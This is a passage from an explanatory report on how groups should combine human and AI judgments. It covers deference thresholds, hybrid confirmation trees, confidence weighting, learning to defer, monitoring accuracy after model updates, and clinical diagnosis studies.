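| 100 | Gave up its right answer (automation bias) | 20 |
| 011 | Switched to the AI's right answer | 110 |
| 010 | Kept its wrong answer (under-reliance) | 40 |

If it leaves the other cases alone, the panel is now right in 870 cases (700 + 60 + 110), 20 more than the AI, which is the difference between the first row and the last. The panel beats the AI only if it has more 101s than 010s, which Campagner and colleagues call *human correction*. It beats its own unaided judgment only if it has more 011s than 100s, which they call *algorithmic correction*.

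They prove that complementarity requires both conditions, and that the two together guarantee it as long as nobody rejects an answer on which the person and the AI agree. If people sometimes reject such answers, the count must include the resulting gains and losses. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the group only has to check human correction, because algorithmic correction then follows.

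Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Rightly held out (101) | Wrongly held out (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
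| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Seeing the AI's answer helped the clinicians in all seven. But even with that help, they outperformed the AI in only three, where they had been more accurate than it to begin with. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a *dominance trap*, in which the AI is stronger and the clinicians fail to pick out the cases where it is wrong. Their explanation is that people come to rely on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

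The counts suggest a different cause. In those four studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, so they rarely deferred when they shouldn't have. But clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right also kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time. A stronger AI is right in more of the disagreements, so the same reluctance to switch leaves more errors uncorrected. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions gave up 36% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, the highest share in any of the seven studies. They still achieved complementarity because they also gave up 77% of their wrong answers.

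Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble a real system's. The largest gain comes from a study of just seven orthopaedists reading 12 spinal X-rays. All seven studies tested individual clinicians, and a panel that argues before deciding may reject the AI's advice more or less often than its members would alone.

### Why confidence cannot replace a record of disputes

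Keeping such records is tedious, and a group might prefer to follow whichever side is more confident in each dispute. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule of this kind is safe. Their theorem covers judges who are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the cases to which a judge gives a 70% chance of yes, 70% turn out to be yes. Any fixed rule for turning the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no will do worse than the least accurate judge in some situations, unless it always follows the same judge.

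An example with 200 questions shows how this can happen.

| First judge | Second judge | Questions | True answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

Both judges are calibrated. Each assigns a 90% chance of yes to 100 questions, of which 90 are yes, and a 40% chance to the other 100, of which 40 are yes. Alone, each gets 150 right. They disagree on 20 questions, where one says 90% and the other says 40%. The group would answer yes to all 20 whether it followed the more confident judge or averaged the two, since the average is 65%. The correct answer to all 20 is no, so the group gets 140 right under either rule. A group that had kept a record of earlier disputes would know to answer no and would get 160 right.

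Each judge's 90% is accurate on average but badly wrong on the questions where the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues explain that, to get a guarantee, a group needs either data on how the judges' answers and errors are related or good reason to believe that the errors are independent. A group can rarely assume independence when people and an AI see the same evidence.

The theorem allows one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain, whatever the other judge thinks, but being 95% sure is not enough. Peng and colleagues suggest an arrangement in which one side normally decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes, much as Meehl allowed for the broken leg.

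### What the experiments have found

Most research on combining people with AI has studied individuals, but the results give groups some idea of what to expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

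The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. One research team found both outcomes with the same experimental design. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at classifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

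Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the AI's error rate is also part of the explanation. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, and when the AI is stronger, that person has fewer of its mistakes to catch and more chances to overrule it wrongly.

These experiments mostly tested systems older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the overall loss did not appear when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss did appear in their newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The agents may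 have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* included the AI working alone. The rest show whether AI helped people, but not whether those people should have deferred to it. A group's own trial will have the same gap unless it scores the AI's unaided answers.

The average loss does not occur in every case. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

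Lack of practice may account for some of the losses elsewhere. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. With that feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with the pair doing 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Even so, telling members how past disputes turned out takes little effort.

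*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, only in a middle range of AI ability. People tend to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own even when both rest on the same evidence, so they count that evidence twice. The AI has to be good enough to make up for this error, but not so good that using the AI alone works better. If the information people and the AI have overlaps enough, there is no such middle range.

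### Retesting when the model changes

An update can leave the AI's accuracy unchanged and still change which cases it gets right. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one mammography AI on 117,709 Norwegian screenings. Among the 200 cancers that surfaced between screenings, the old version gave its highest risk score to 90 and the new version to 89. But the new version had raised 23 of the 200 to the highest score and moved 24 out of it.

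Such swaps matter to a group that relies on the AI to catch the group's mistakes. Suppose an update to the AI in the 1,000-case example fixes 40 of its errors in cases the group had right, but introduces 40 errors in cases only the AI had right. The AI still scores 85%, but it and the group are now both wrong in 110 cases instead of 70, so the best score achievable by choosing between their answers falls from 93% to 89%. An arbiter now has to be right in more than 73% of disputes to beat deference, up from 65%.

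Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that updates to small open language models made many previously correct answers wrong. On one programming test, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. No warning sign predicted these failures across all tasks and updates. The rate can be much lower in newer systems. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash for grading search results made only 2.3% of judgments worse under one prompt, though another prompt gave higher rates for nearly every model family.

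An update can also shift the scale on which an AI gives its scores. Chen and colleagues describe a tuberculosis system whose median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 with a new version. Clinics that kept the old threshold would have seen specificity fall from 46% to 23%. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that the newer software was better at detecting signs of tuberculosis, so the drop would have come from keeping the old threshold. Updates also changed how harshly language models graded essays, according to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). Claude Sonnet's agreement score rose from version 4 to 4.5, then fell in version 4.6.

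Suppliers do not always announce such changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gave several chatbots the same items every day for a month. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out, although its name stayed the same. A group can catch this by giving its AI the same cases every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones, since a lasting shift in answers to the same cases must come from the system.

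An AI's performance can also drop when the cases change, even if the AI doesn't. Kelly and colleagues set their AI's threshold using screenings from about 2016, then tested it in two London services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers adjusted the threshold after about two weeks. The AI's results weren't used in anyone's care during the test, so they caused no unnecessary recalls.

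A new version should go through the same silent trial, alongside the old one and on the same cases. The group should decide beforehand what result would make it keep the old version or go back to it, because members who have grown used to the new one may explain away bad figures.

### Continuing to check with blind samples

Once a group defers, its members stop making the independent judgments that justified deference. To keep the joint table up to date, the group can set aside a random sample of new cases, have members answer them before seeing the AI's output, and find out the correct answer to each.

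The sample has to include cases on which everyone agrees and cases that the AI has cleared. If a clinic follows up only the patients the AI flags, it will learn about false alarms and almost nothing about misses. If following up everybody would cost too much, the clinic can follow up a random one in twenty of the cleared patients and count each missed case it finds as twenty. In a Lesotho survey that Chen and colleagues cite, changing how unverified cases were handled raised the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis from 0.83% to 2.72%.

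The smaller the decline a group wants to detect, the more cases it needs to check. Suppose the AI was right 90% of the time when the group adopted it. To detect a fall to 85%, members need to check about 250 cases. They would expect 225 right answers from an unchanged AI, and could conclude that accuracy has fallen if they find 217 or fewer. That rule gives a false alarm roughly one time in twenty and catches a real fall to 85% about four times in five. Detecting a fall to 80% with the same reliability takes only about 70 cases.

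A committee that decides 1,000 cases a year and checks a tenth of them would need two and a half years to collect 250 checked cases. It could check a larger share at first, or accept that it will notice only big declines quickly. It should not apply the same alarm rule to the growing total every month, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians have stricter rules for repeated checks.

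Checking whether an AI is still accurate is much harder when the condition is rare. To learn whether an AI still finds 90% of cancers, a screening service needs 250 women who have cancer. At the Danish rate of about eight per 1,000 screenings, it would have to screen about 31,000 women to find them. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly swings that could easily hide a decline, so small services may have to pool their results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring them after release.

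## Choosing a rule for combining human and AI judgments

A group that has tested an AI on past cases knows roughly how accurate its members and the AI are, and perhaps which of them was right when they disagreed. It still needs a rule for combining their answers. The options range from showing people the AI's advice to letting the AI decide alone. They differ in how much human work they require and how much the group has to know beforehand.

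### Showing people the AI's advice

Most organisations that put AI alongside experts use it as an advisor. This arrangement fits easily into existing procedures and leaves a person in charge, and people with advice usually do better than people without it. The size of the improvement depends on what they do when they disagree with the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues found that when people disagreed with the AI, they adopted only 34% of its right answers, along with 20% of its wrong ones.

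If members are right 75% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, a member and the AI are both right in 60% of cases. In another 15%, only the member is right. At the rates above, the member keeps that answer four times out of five, which adds 12 percentage points. In 20% of cases only the AI is right, and the member switches about a third of the time, which adds about 7. The advised member is therefore right in about 79% of cases, more often than without advice but slightly less often than the AI.

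One possible remedy is to have the AI explain its answer. Four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed included versions with explanations, such as highlights on the words that led the AI to call a review fake. The explanations had no consistent effect on how well people told right advice from wrong, or on how readily they followed the advice.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment on the cause of this reluctance. Participants trusted the AI about as much as they should have, but put too much faith in their own information. Earlier work had attributed the reluctance to distrust of the AI. If expert panels also put too much faith in their own information, showing members their own error rates may help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

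AI advice can also make people less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* attributes this to people double-counting evidence they share with the AI. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI's advice helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI's advice lowers people's accuracy, so the group should not use it until a stronger version is available. When the overlap is large, the group should never use the AI as an advisor, and should rely on unaided judgment until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In this model, improving the AI does not reduce the overlap if it still draws on the same sources.

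### Asking a second person to settle disputes

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI, so nobody has to change their mind. Berger and colleagues compared this rule with AI as advisor in their ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate in all ten, and by 4.45 percentage points across the pooled data. In four of the ten, the difference could have been due to chance.

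The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, the second person chose its answer 71% of the time, while advised people switched to it 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, while advised people rejected it 80% of the time. For 1,000 cases, those averages work out roughly as follows.

| | Disputes | Advised person right | Tie-breaker right |
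|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

The tree does better here because the AI was right in most disputes. At these rates, AI as advisor would do better if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of disputes.

On average, the tree did no better than adopting the AI's answer in every dispute. Either rule would have been right in 210 of the 340 disputes, but adopting the AI's answer requires no tie-breakers. Results for individual datasets differ a good deal from the average because the AI's accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%. The 52% was for ChatGPT 3.5 judging news headlines, while the other datasets used specialised classifiers, most of them several years old.

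Berger and colleagues built the tree afterwards from answers that people had given alone, so nobody in these studies worked in one, and the tie-breakers did not know that there was a dispute or what the AI had said. Real arbiters usually know both, as did those in the London screening replay by Warren and colleagues. A group that wants the published gains should probably send the tie-breaker the case without either answer.

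#### How accurate the tree should be

Call the accuracy of each person h and the accuracy of the AI a, and assume that all errors are unrelated. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability h × a.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right, with probability h × (1 − a) × h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right, with probability (1 − h) × a × h.

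These add up to h[h + 2a(1 − h)]. When h is 75% and a is 80%, the tree compares with the alternatives as follows.

| Rule | Accuracy | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 1 |
| One person with the AI's advice | 79% | 1 |
| AI alone | 80% | 0 |
| Three people voting | 84.4% | 2.38 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 86.3% | 1.35 |

The three-voter rule uses fewer than three people on average because the third votes only if the first two disagree. The tree needs its tie-breaker in 35% of cases. In the ten datasets, the rate was 22% for judging book reviews and 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews, while experienced endoscopists would have needed a tie-breaker in 20% of cases. Whether the tree saves work depends on how the group decides now. A clinic where two radiologists read every scan would save work, but one where a single doctor decides would need more staff.

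The tree is a majority vote between two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when the first person and the AI disagree. If errors are unrelated, the order of the two people doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time, the other 75%, and the AI 80%. The tree is right 91.5% of the time in either order, but the better judge sees every case when going first and only 35% of them when breaking ties. A hospital should therefore use its senior specialist as the tie-breaker.

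A poor tie-breaker can make the tree perform worse than AI as advisor. Berger and colleagues sorted people in five of the datasets into low, middle and high performers. When a high performer broke ties, the tree beat AI as advisor by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for high performers. When a low performer broke ties, the tree did one to three points worse than AI as advisor.

The group can also adjust which errors the tree makes, which it could not do with three human voters. If the AI gives a score, the group chooses the threshold above which the AI counts as voting yes. If the threshold is low enough, the AI always votes yes, so a yes from either person is enough. If it is high enough, the AI always votes no, so both people must say yes. A cancer screening service more concerned about missed cancers than false alarms would set a low threshold.

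### When the AI should outvote two people

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues also tested the tree against human voting and against the AI alone, using six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, reoffending and geopolitical forecasting. The tree beat a vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat votes of 15 people. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets.

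The formula gives the point at which that should happen. The tree beats the AI when h² + 2ah(1 − h) is greater than a. Moving the terms that contain a to one side gives h² > a[1 − 2h(1 − h)], and the expression in brackets equals h² + (1 − h)². So the group should defer fully to the AI once

a > h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

The threshold rises with members' accuracy. It is 69% for members who are right 60% of the time, 90% for those who are right 75% of the time, and almost 99% for those who are right 90% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The AI scored 87% on that task, well above the threshold of 52%.

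The threshold is easier to understand as odds. A member who is right 75% of the time is right three times for every time they are wrong, so their odds are 3 to 1. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and two such members independently say yes, the odds that they are right are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1. An AI that is right 90% of the time also has odds of 9 to 1, so its judgment should count as much as the two members' agreement. If the AI is more accurate than that, the group should follow it even when both members disagree with it.

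Since the odds multiply, their logarithms add. A group can therefore weight each judge's vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy, and choose the answer with the greater total weight. A judge who is right half the time gets zero weight. If the judges' errors are unrelated and each judge is equally good at recognising a yes and a no, no other way of combining the votes is more accurate.

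| AI accuracy | Its vote, in votes of members who are right 75% of the time | Members who must all disagree to outvote it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 3 (two only tie with it) |
| 95% | 2.7 | 3 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 5 |

With two people and an AI that is right between 50% and 90% of the time, weighting votes by accuracy never changes the result of a simple majority vote, so simple majority is already the best rule available. Weights begin to matter in larger panels. Suppose five members are each right 75% of the time and an AI is right 95% of the time. A majority vote between the AI and any two members would be less accurate than the AI alone. But if the panel follows the AI unless at least four of the five members disagree with it, the result is right 96.7% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the five members voting without the AI.

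### What shared errors do to these figures

By this arithmetic, the tree should have beaten the AI in some of those six datasets. In the reoffending dataset, the "AI" was a small statistical model that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier offences. It was only slightly more accurate than the people but still beat the tree. The likely reason is that the judges' errors were related.

Berger and colleagues measured agreement between judges with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was above zero both among people and between people and the AI. In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled other people's more than they resembled the AI's.

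Berger and colleagues worked out the effect on the tree by treating the first person as a leader. The AI and the tie-breaker each copy the leader's answer with some probability and otherwise answer independently, in proportions that keep their overall accuracy unchanged. For members who are 75% accurate and an AI that is 80% accurate, the equations give these results.

| Kappa, person and AI | Kappa, person and person | Three people voting | Tree | AI accuracy above which deference wins |
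|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.4% | 86.3% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 79.6% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 78.4% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% |

At a kappa of 0.3, the tree's lead over an AI that is 80% accurate shrinks from six points to one. At 0.5, the group would do better to defer to the AI. The last row, where people resemble each other more than they resemble the AI, is closer to what Berger and colleagues usually found. There, the tree beats three human voters by a wider margin but hardly beats the AI, because a tie-breaker who thinks like the first person will seldom correct that person's mistakes.

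A group that calculates the 90% threshold from accuracy figures alone will therefore keep overruling an AI that it should defer to. It can reduce this problem by choosing a tie-breaker who has different training from the first person, or different information about the case. A second language model is a less promising tie-breaker, because language models tend to make the same errors.

In unlucky cases, a majority does worse than every one of its members. Suppose three judges answer ten questions. All three are right on four of them, and each judge is the only one right on two of the other six. Each judge scores six out of ten, but the majority scores four. The theorem of Peng and colleagues applies to majority voting, so the tree carries the same risk. Unlike more elaborate rules, the tree needs no past data to set up, but a group needs such data to find out whether it works.

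### Averaging probabilities and weighting by confidence

Judges who give probabilities provide more information than judges who vote yes or no. The simplest way to combine probabilities is to average them. Averaging requires no data and softens the effect of one person's wild guess, but the average can never be more confident than the most confident judge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a rare disease for which a doctor has evidence from the bedside and an AI has evidence from laboratory tests. Neither alone is confident enough to start treatment, so their average won't be either, even if the combined evidence would justify it.

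For example, suppose one patient in 100 has the disease, and the doctor and the AI each put the chance at 20% for this patient. Their average is 20%. But each has found evidence that raised the chance from 1% to 20%, multiplying the odds by about 25. If the two pieces of evidence are unrelated, the group should multiply the original odds by 25 twice, which gives a chance of 86%. If the doctor and the AI both used the same blood test, the chance is still 20%. To know which answer is right, the group has to know what evidence each judgment was based on.

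Multiplying the odds when the evidence overlaps makes the group far too confident. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a method with this problem. The AI gives a probability for each possible answer, and a person names one. The method then adjusts the AI's probabilities by how often people choose that answer when it is right and when it is wrong, as if the person had drawn on separate evidence. When people and the AI classified the same photographs, the best-calibrated AI, whose probabilities were most accurate, never produced the best combination, because the human answer repeated much of the information already reflected in the AI's probabilities. For skin lesions, the researchers also simulated a person who knew the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion but could not see the image. With that person, better calibration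 did improve the combination.

A group with data from past cases can learn how much weight to give each judge instead of assuming that the judges' evidence is separate. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that takes seconds to run. Each judge chooses one of two answers and states a confidence. The regression multiplies each judge's confidence by that judge's weight, counts it for or against the first answer, and adds up the results. Judges who are overconfident, or who repeat what others have contributed, get smaller weights.

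Researchers tested a confidence-weighted method of combining human and AI judgments on 100 summaries of neuroscience studies, each paired with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the findings. Human experts and three Llama 2 models from 2023 had to pick the real summary, and the models did better. Even so, adding an expert improved every combination of models, because the experts and the models found different cases difficult. When the researchers ignored confidence and weighted only the answers, adding an expert no longer reliably improved the results.

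Confidence made no such difference when people and older image classifiers identified blurred photographs, and teams made up only of classifiers did better without it. A group should therefore check whether its members are right more often when they say they are sure before using their confidence. Yáñez and colleagues chose the Llama models because these were not too far ahead of the experts, and they expected adding people to help less as models improve.

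### Learning which cases to pass to people

All of these rules except the AI alone need at least one person for every case. *Learning to defer* trains an AI to decide some cases itself and defer to a person on the rest. The idea goes back to classifiers from the 1950s that could decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* set out the modern version, in which the AI should defer when its own expected error is higher than the expert's. For example, if the expert gets 80% of similar cases right, the AI should defer when it is 70% sure of its best answer and decide the case itself when it is 90% sure.

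The system learns whether to answer a case or defer to an expert by training on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. During training, it adjusts a score for each possible answer and a score for deferring, and it raises the deferral score on cases the expert got right. On a new case, it chooses the option with the highest score.

The AI has to predict when the person will be right without having all the information the person has. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this can cause a loss that no amount of training removes. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time about patients with identical records, whether or not they have mentioned a telling symptom to their doctor. The doctor is right 95% of the time about the half who have mentioned it and 65% of the time about the rest. The AI can't separate the two groups, so it estimates the doctor's accuracy at 80%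 for every patient, keeps all the cases, and is right 85% of the time. If the doctor took only the patients who had mentioned the symptom, the two together would be right 90% of the time. The doctor knows which patients those are, so the group could let the doctor claim cases as well as receive them from the AI.

Even perfect routing wastes information when the machine and the expert each know half of what is needed. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a puzzle that has four possible answers and two clues. The machine sees one clue and the expert sees the other. If the four answers are equally likely and the two clues together settle which is right, each side alone can only narrow it down to two. Whoever receives the case will be right half the time, but they would always be right if they combined their clues. Rules that combine answers do better than routing in such cases.

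People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They built a system that uses the expert's recent successes and failures to decide whether to pass on another case. It beat standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell. A real system would need to find out quickly whether the expert was right, but in cancer screening some answers take years to arrive.

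### Letting the AI decide alone

A simpler way to divide the work is to let the AI decide whenever it is confident and leave the other cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking experiment, in which they showed participants the probability that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave to each statement being true. Participants who could see GPT-4o's answer were right less often than GPT-4o when it was confident, and more often when it was unsure.

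From these figures the researchers predicted which arrangement would be most accurate, then tested it in a second round. The best one let GPT-4o decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its probability. It did significantly better than letting GPT-4o decide everything. Leaving out the probability made no detectable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing who decided each case. Agarwal and colleagues found that if people have to decide every case, they should see the AI's probability, and that three levels (probably false, uncertain, probably true) worked about as well as an exact figure.

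The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming people would respond to any given probability as they had before. The best arrangement still left some cases to people, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* predicts the same trend in theory. If AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually becomes the most accurate option, no matter how little its information overlaps with theirs.

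How soon a group reaches that point depends mostly on how much relevant information its members have that the AI lacks. The fact-checkers were untrained participants judging statements about publicly known facts, so they could add little to what a language model had already learned. Doctors who have examined the patient, or committee members who have visited the site, may still improve on the judgments of a much stronger AI.

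## Medical diagnosis and cancer screening

A biopsy or the later course of an illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right, so medicine is a good field for testing panels that mix doctors with AI. The results depend heavily on how good the AI is and on whether the doctors and the AI judge separately.

### Pooling lists of diagnoses

Zöller and colleagues formed panels by combining the answers of doctors who had separately solved written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. About 3,700 physicians, most of them still in training, had supplied 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses for 2,133 cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues, 2024), gives a sample case in which a 40-year-old woman has had worsening chest pain for two weeks, with a cough, fever and breathlessness.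 She wheezes, her chest X-ray is normal, and her history includes recent construction in Ohio.

Doctors describe the same illness in different words, which would split the votes for it. The researchers therefore matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that includes more than 83,000 disorders. Matching the words was enough for 84% of the doctors' answers and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the researchers used software to find the entry closest in meaning. When they ran it on answers already matched by wording, it produced the same entry 99.4% of the time.

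Each diagnosis then earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on, multiplied by the weight of whoever proposed it. Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 puts a fungal lung infection first in the Ohio case, while a model with a weight of 1.5 puts pneumonia first and the fungal infection second. The fungal infection scores 1.75 and pneumonia 1.5, so the panel ranks the fungal infection first, even though the model, which has more weight, ranked pneumonia first.

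The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Every weight started at 1 and rose with each right answer, in proportion to the share of the panel that got the case wrong. In a panel of five, a member gained 0.8 for being the only one to get a case right and nothing if everyone got it right. All the doctors shared one weight, because many had solved only a few cases.

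The five models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, differed widely in accuracy.

| | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 63% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 41% | 55% |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23% | 45% |
| All five combined | 48% | 72% |

Combining the models made the list of possible diagnoses more complete but did not improve its first choice. Combining them would therefore help a doctor who wants possibilities to check, but not a clinic that intends to act on the top answer.

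Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than doctors or models alone. A combined list can contain the right diagnosis only if a member proposed it, so overlap between the original lists limits the gain. A single physician listed the right diagnosis in 51% of cases, and adding the most helpful model's list could raise that to about 76%. Five physicians together listed it in 78% of cases, and the most helpful model could raise that only to about 85%.

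Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors improved the group's accuracy more than adding another doctor did. Even Llama 2, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually helped a little. Adding a single doctor also improved every model's accuracy, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Correct answers coincided and ranked highest when the answers were combined, because wrong answers were spread over thousands of possible diagnoses. The models' answers matched each other more than they matched the doctors' answers, especially when the models were wrong.

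Zöller and colleagues regard these gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine or extremely difficult ones, and nobody had to examine a patient or decide which tests to order. The models' scores also depended on the prompt. Claude 3 Opus put the right diagnosis first in 38% of cases under the worst prompt and 49% under the best, a wider gap than the table shows between Claude and Gemini. A hospital that tests a model with one hastily written prompt could badly underestimate it.

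### What doctors can add to a much stronger AI

The best model gained the least from a physician's help, which suggests that the benefit shrinks as models improve. In October 2026, *Science* published a test of a far stronger system, Microsoft's MAI-DxO. It uses an AI model to simulate a panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

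According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's system solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials solved 22%.

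A simulated panel is itself an aggregate, but its members are much less independent than five doctors. If they all run on the same model, they probably share most of its blind spots. Dmytro Syzov's account of the study for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models and some further improvement to the panel arrangement. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the extra gain from the panel was limited in emergency cases.

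The physicians in the comparison worked alone. Park and Syzov both point out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and the study tested neither. But if a hospital had only generalists like these, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, the 304 cases would divide roughly as follows.

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 91 | 161 |
| AI wrong | 19 | 33 |

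Someone who always knew whether to believe the physician or the AI would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. But when exactly one of them is right, it is the AI about nine times in ten, so a physician who overruled the AI at every disagreement would greatly reduce accuracy.

The figure of 19 cases is probably too high, since cases that are hard for an AI tend to be hard for people too. In the data of Zöller and colleagues, physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only 30% to 38% of those that a given model missed. A similar drop here would leave 11 to 14 cases in which the physician could supply the diagnosis the AI missed.

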